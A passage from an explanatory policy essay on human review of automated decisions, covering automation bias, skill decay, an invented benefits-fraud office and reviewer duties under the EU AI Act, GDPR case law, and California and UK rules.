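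Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They accept that better tools can help, but not that they will solve the problem, because no display can give a tired person a break or restore knowledge they have lost. Automated checks could also spare the official many of the 804 requests, for example by confirming that a letter went to the right employer, so that the official could concentrate on the few steps that need judgement.

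### Keeping the skill

The most common proposal is regular work without the system. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling practice with the AI off and measuring people's performance separately with and without it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted work.

The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that unaided work is enough to maintain skill. After the clinics introduced AI, doctors performed 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If AI did cause the decline, working without AI almost half the time didn't prevent it. But the doctors weren't doing these colonoscopies as training, and the study's design included no way for them to learn which growths they had missed. Practice with feedback might work better, but neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested it.

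Randomly chosen claims would make poor practice material for the benefits official. Only 2% are incorrect, so at 15 minutes per file the official would work for 12.5 hours, on average, to see one incorrect claim. The office could instead give each official 40 past claims every quarter, half of them incorrect, and hide the flags. The official would decide each claim and then see what a full investigation had found. The exercise would take each official ten hours a quarter, and no claimant would wait longer or lose money because of it.

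The same exercise would measure whether skills were declining. Ten officials would review 200 incorrect claims in total, enough to estimate the team's hit rate to within about 7 percentage points. The office should show the flags to some officials and hide them from others, then swap the groups the next quarter. If performance with flags stays high while performance without them falls, the office is becoming dependent on the system. It can then decide which skills officials need to keep. It may be acceptable for them to become slower at adding up payslips, but they must still be able to tell when a payslip is missing.

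Other remedies address fatigue more than skill. Breaks and shorter shifts cost little, and an office can plant errors to see when a reviewer needs a break. It can also watch for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge performance. Officials who know their reviews are timed can also leave a file open without reading it.

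## What the law requires of reviewers

Whether an organisation must give its reviewers training, time and authority depends on the country and, in the European Union, on the date. The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but most will not apply until December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018, so courts have already had to consider when a person's involvement is more than a formality. Langer and colleagues report that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have rules similar to the AI Act's but less specific.

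### The AI Act's duties

The Act's oversight rules cover high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam scoring as examples. The Act's own list, Annex III, also includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits. If the invented benefits office were in the EU, its system would almost certainly be high-risk.

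Having an official check every flag would not change the system's classification. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not affect how a system is classified. Human oversight is a requirement that high-risk systems must meet.

Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system or places it on the market, to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, listed in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

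| What Article 14(4) covers | What it could mean for the benefits official |
|---|---|
| Understanding the system's capacities and limitations, and monitoring it for anomalies | Knowing that 73% of flags are wrong, and noticing a sudden run of flags on seasonal workers |
| Remaining aware of automation bias | Knowing that a flag can make a weak case look convincing |
| Interpreting the output correctly | Knowing that "incorrect" beside a claim is a prediction, not a finding |
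| Deciding not to use the output, or overriding or reversing it | Clearing a claim so that the payment goes out |
| Intervening or stopping the system safely | Halting the flags after a fault in the data |

These abilities overlap with the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Overriding and stopping are forms of causal power, understanding and interpreting are forms of epistemic access, and awareness of automation bias may help with self-control. The list doesn't cover the fourth condition, fitting intentions. A provider could therefore comply in full and still sell the system to an office that rewards officials for confirming flags quickly. The list also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can dispute how much it has to do.

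Article 14(5) is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a database. The deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

If two reviewers each have a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 0, each rejects 77% of wrong matches and confirms 77% of right ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 5% of wrong matches get past both, compared with 23% for one reviewer, but both confirm only 60% of right matches. The protection is weaker if the same blurred image misleads both people. The two-reviewer rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

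The deployer's main duty towards reviewers, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The article does not specify a qualification, a number of training hours or a minimum hit rate, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

"Necessary" presumably means necessary for effective oversight, since Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. On that reading, an office whose officials catch only a quarter of the wrong flags would struggle to show that they were competent, whatever courses they had taken. An office that allows one minute per file would also struggle to show that it provides the necessary support.

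Article 26 also gives deployers duties that no individual reviewer could fulfil. Deployers must monitor the system, keep any of its logs they control for at least six months, and tell people that they are subject to its use. Deployers that have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

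### What changed in 2026

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as benefits, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. The stated reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

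Systems already in use have longer to comply. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new date, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A recruiter could therefore buy CV-sorting software in 2027 and use it for years without meeting Article 26(2). Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. The invented office could wait until then if it already had its system and the developer did not change the design. Disputes are likely over whether retraining the model on new claims counts as a significant change.

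One duty on staff competence already applies to all AI systems, but the 2026 regulation weakened it. From February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", considering people's training and experience, the context, and the people on whom they use the system, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The European Union's reasons were that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

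The change probably makes less difference to reviewers than it seems, because the old duty was vague and general courses seem to offer reviewers little protection against wrong advice. Article 26(2) is the provision that could require specific knowledge of the system and the work. But until December 2027 at the earliest, a benefits office could satisfy the AI Act's rules on staff competence with a general course that doesn't cover the false alarms produced by the office's own system.

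Another amendment could help offices that want to look for discrimination. The GDPR protects ethnicity as a special category of data, which makes it harder to compare wrong flags across ethnic groups. As an exception, the new Article 4a lets deployers process such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The article does not oblige deployers to run these checks.

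### Standards that are still missing

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into technical requirements. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

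The first standard, EN 18286, is now available. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI. Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. A separate standard on human oversight was still in development that month.

The German standards institute, DIN, published a draft of the oversight standard in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft's contents list has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and testing for it. If the final version requires such tests, a provider could no longer rely on a warning label alone. The list also includes overload, training material and ways to override an output. However, the headings on reviewers' competency and independence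 appear only under remote biometric identification, so the standard may give the benefits office less help in deciding what its officials need to know.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a non-binding guide to Article 14 for organisations that do not want to wait for the standards. The standards bodies have also drawn criticism for their secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in November 2026. The standards will settle much of what "effective" oversight means in practice, so the people affected by these systems have good reason to want to see how they are written.

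### When human involvement is meaningful

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent are exempt, but they still require safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

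The article covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, but an organisation cannot avoid it by adding a person who approves everything, according to guidelines on automated decisions that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018. The person's involvement must be more than a token gesture. They need the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If employees routinely apply a system's results without any real influence over them, the decision is still solely automated.

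Formal authority is therefore not enough. For example, the Polish client advisers whose managers prohibited overrides could hardly have had meaningful influence. In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority consulted on questions that organisations could use to assess human intervention, grouped under people, technology and design, process, and governance. Under this approach, a well-trained official could still fail to review an output meaningfully because they cannot see the evidence on screen or do not have time to read it.

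### SCHUFA and the passenger-records case

The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender decides on the loan. The case concerned a woman who had been refused a loan and wanted information about her SCHUFA score. According to the referring German court, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

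In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier conclude that a reviewer's formal and substantive powers are not enough to determine whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. A deployer could assign a trained and authorised reviewer, as Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR if the reviewer nearly always follows the output.

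This makes sense as protection against rubber-stamping, but it tests how much the system influences decisions rather than whether the reviewer is competent. If an official overturned most of the system's flags at random, it would be hard to argue that the office draws strongly on them. A careful official who rarely overrides a system because it is usually right, however, might look like a rubber stamp. That official's office would need records of what the official examined, since the low override rate would count against it.

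The Court said more about the review itself in an earlier case about airline passengers' data, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). EU law lets member states compare passenger records with databases and risk criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, but an employee must review each match individually. In its 2022 ruling, the Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers found that at least five out of six people identified were wrong matches. The predictive value was therefore at most 17%, lower than the invented system's 27%.

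The Court treated human review as one of the safeguards that this error rate made necessary. Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for checking whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in such crimes. The criteria must also enable reviewers to check that the automated processing does not discriminate. Where appropriate, the authorities must prefer the result of the individual review to the automated result.

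Checking for discrimination is the hardest of these tasks because a single file can't show unequal rates. A border official who reviews one match can see a forbidden criterion if the system displays it, but cannot see that the system wrongly selects people of one nationality twice as often as others. The Court also required the authorities to document their processing so that they and others can verify that it is lawful. An analyst would need those records to find the discrimination that individual reviewers miss.

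### More specific rules in California and Britain

Some laws describe the reviewer's task more closely than Article 26(2).

| Rule | What the reviewer needs or does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Necessary competence, training, authority and support | Applies from December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| EU guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | Has authority and competence to change the decision, and considers all relevant data | In use, but not binding |
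| California's privacy regulations | Knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | In force, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these provisions |
| California's law on insurance denials | Is a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, and considers the patient's own circumstances | In force since January 2025 |
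| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Has "meaningful" involvement in the decision | In force since February 2026 |

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Technology falls outside that definition if the business's reviewer meets all three conditions in the table. Otherwise, with some exceptions, the business must tell people about the technology and let them opt out.

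The conditions are more useful than the word "competence" alone. An official who doesn't know that most flags are wrong arguably can't interpret them, and one who never opens the payslips isn't analysing other relevant information. But the regulations give businesses a strong incentive to say that their reviewers meet the conditions, because doing so removes other duties. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a high-risk system stays high-risk however good its reviewers are.

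The Physicians Make Decisions Act, which covers insurance denials, is narrower and stricter. Insurers may use an algorithm when they review claims, but only a licensed physician or other health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must be competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, so a dermatologist would not automatically be qualified to reject heart surgery. The reviewer must also consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual clinical circumstances.

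The law also forbids the software from basing its determination solely on group data, which addresses injustice by generalisation. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing, as Cigna did about PxDx, that its system is simple sorting software. A physician who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't have considered a recommendation, a history and the individual circumstances. A legislature can be this specific because medicine already has licences and specialties, but no equivalent licence exists for reviewing benefit flags.

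The 2025 Act replaced the UK's version of Article 22 and allows significant automated decisions more widely, provided that people receive information and can make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

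The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, gave more detail in its guidance on AI and data protection, issued before the Act. Under this guidance, reviewers should actively check a recommendation, weigh it against all available data and other factors, and have the authority and competence to override it. Ministers could make this approach binding or set a much lower standard.

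### The criticism of naming automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in the Act's history to explain why it names only automation bias. They mainly object that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of this bias, when the deployer controls much of what causes it, including workload, training and accountability. A provider that designs a clear screen still can't stop an office from assigning 200 files a day.

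They argue that courts could close this gap by reading Articles 14 and 26(2) together, so that "necessary competence" includes awareness of automation bias. This is plausible, since the Act's drafters thought the bias important enough to name. But the text doesn't require that reading, and deployers can't be sure of it until a court rules.

Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will treat the duty as one of notification and just add a warning to the instructions. They think this wouldn't be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a provider can't know whether oversight is effective if it never checks whether its warning works. Skitka's experiment supports them, since neither training about the bias nor a prompt to verify significantly reduced omissions.

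Another danger is that providers might protect themselves by designing systems that encourage reviewers to doubt every output. In signal detection terms, this would lower the criterion without raising d′. That could help the invented office, where most flags are wrong, but if 95% of flags were right, officials would overturn many correct ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as decisions do not pass to machines. Under that choice, some people could be refused loans because a reviewer wrongly overruled the system.

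As a remedy, *Automation Bias in the AI Act* proposes that the technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, covering algorithm aversion and other biases as well as automation bias. The duty would then change as evidence accumulates. The paper chose standards because it considered an amendment to the Act unlikely any time soon. The EU amended the Act within a year of the paper appearing but left Article 14 unchanged.

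A reference to research would make it harder to defend a warning label as sufficient, but it would be difficult to apply because the research often conflicts. Some studies support asking people to decide before they see the output, but this failed in the heart-sound trial, so a small provider could reasonably ask which result it has to follow. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that regulators will hesitate to demand an experiment for every system, and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists as a cheaper option.

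Reviewers may also not know what kind of unfairness they are supposed to detect. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats selection as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails its provider's test. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law does not use the 80% rule. The law looks more at context, so the reviewer isn't bound by the provider's measure and has to make a legal judgement that even courts find difficult.

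The Act's coverage also has a gap. Under Article 6(3), a provider can declare that a system in an Annex III field is not high-risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias could make such a system influential anyway, and that the provider itself decides whether the exemption applies. The exemption excludes systems that profile people, which narrows the gap for decisions about individuals. A system that scores claimants from their personal data, for example, would normally not qualify.

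### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that they take three approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion to override the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. He argues that all three assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, an assumption the evidence does not support.

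If that assumption is false, the policies may do harm. An agency can defend a flawed or discriminatory system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and the public may accept a system it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Robodebt partly fits this description, since employees formally processed debt notices that many of them did not properly review.

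Green proposes replacing this reliance on individuals with oversight by institutions. An agency would first have to justify using any algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only if they approved. This would shift the burden of proof from the people who object to a system to the agency that wants to use it.

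For the invented office, this would mean running a trial with seeded errors before the system affected any claimant. If officials caught too few wrong flags, the office would have to change the review, improve the system or abandon it. Amsterdam similarly piloted Smart Check and then abandoned it.

Much of the evidence supports Green's position, including the Joint Research Centre's experiment with European professionals. But child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County often made the right decision despite a faulty score. Their performance is a reason to test each arrangement, as Green's proposal would require, rather than assume that human review never works.

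Institutional approval also can't replace review of individual cases. Even if a legislature approved a benefits system on excellent evidence, the fruit picker would still need someone to read her insurer's letter. Public bodies may approve a bad system, particularly if it is expected to save money at the expense of people with little political influence. The AI Act includes some institutional checks, such as registration and, for many public deployers, an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. It does not require public approval or evidence that reviewers catch errors.

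### Duties that a court could test

Courts can use ordinary records to check compliance with some of these duties, but others depend on what a reviewer knew or thought, or on a standard that nobody has set.

| Duty | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two people separately verify a biometric match | Two records with times and names | Whether one knew the other's decision |
| The reviewer has authority to change the outcome | Software permissions, written instructions, past overrides | Informal pressure from managers |
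| The reviewer considers the relevant information | Documents opened, time spent, written reasons | Opening a file is not the same as reading it |
| The reviewer has the necessary competence | Training records, results on seeded errors | No agreed minimum |
| The provider enables awareness of automation bias | Instructions, screen design, expert testimony | Awareness is an internal state |
| The organisation supports AI literacy | Any record of measures taken | No required level |

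Authority is among the easiest requirements to test. If a payment stays frozen after an official clears the claim, or a manager's email forbids overrides, a judge can see the problem without psychological evidence. Courts can also ask an organisation to show that review took place. In 2023, Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that employees had been involved in its decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts, but the court was not convinced that their role was much more than symbolic.

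Automation bias is much harder to prove. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a lawsuit usually concerns one decision or a few, while establishing a bias takes many. An official who confirmed one wrong flag may have been biased, careless or misled by a missing payslip. Re-running the office's review as an experiment would be expensive, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine time stamps for signs of inattention. The time stamps would be persuasive if they showed sixty confirmations in ten minutes, but would prove very little if the sixty were spread over a day.

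Under the GDPR, the fruit picker could sue the office herself, and the office would have to show that it had complied. The AI Act leaves enforcement mainly to public authorities. She could complain to one, and it could fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching Article 14 or 26, but each member state decides to what extent public bodies such as a benefits office can be fined.

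Competence falls between authority and awareness in how easily a court could assess it. A court could compare an official's training with the provider's instructions, but a certificate doesn't establish that the official can recognise a wrong flag. The most direct evidence would come from tests that plant errors for reviewers to catch. Collecting those results would be legally risky for the office, because a low detection rate would help a claimant prove that the review was inadequate. As long as the tests are voluntary, an office that doubts its reviewers has a legal reason not to run them.
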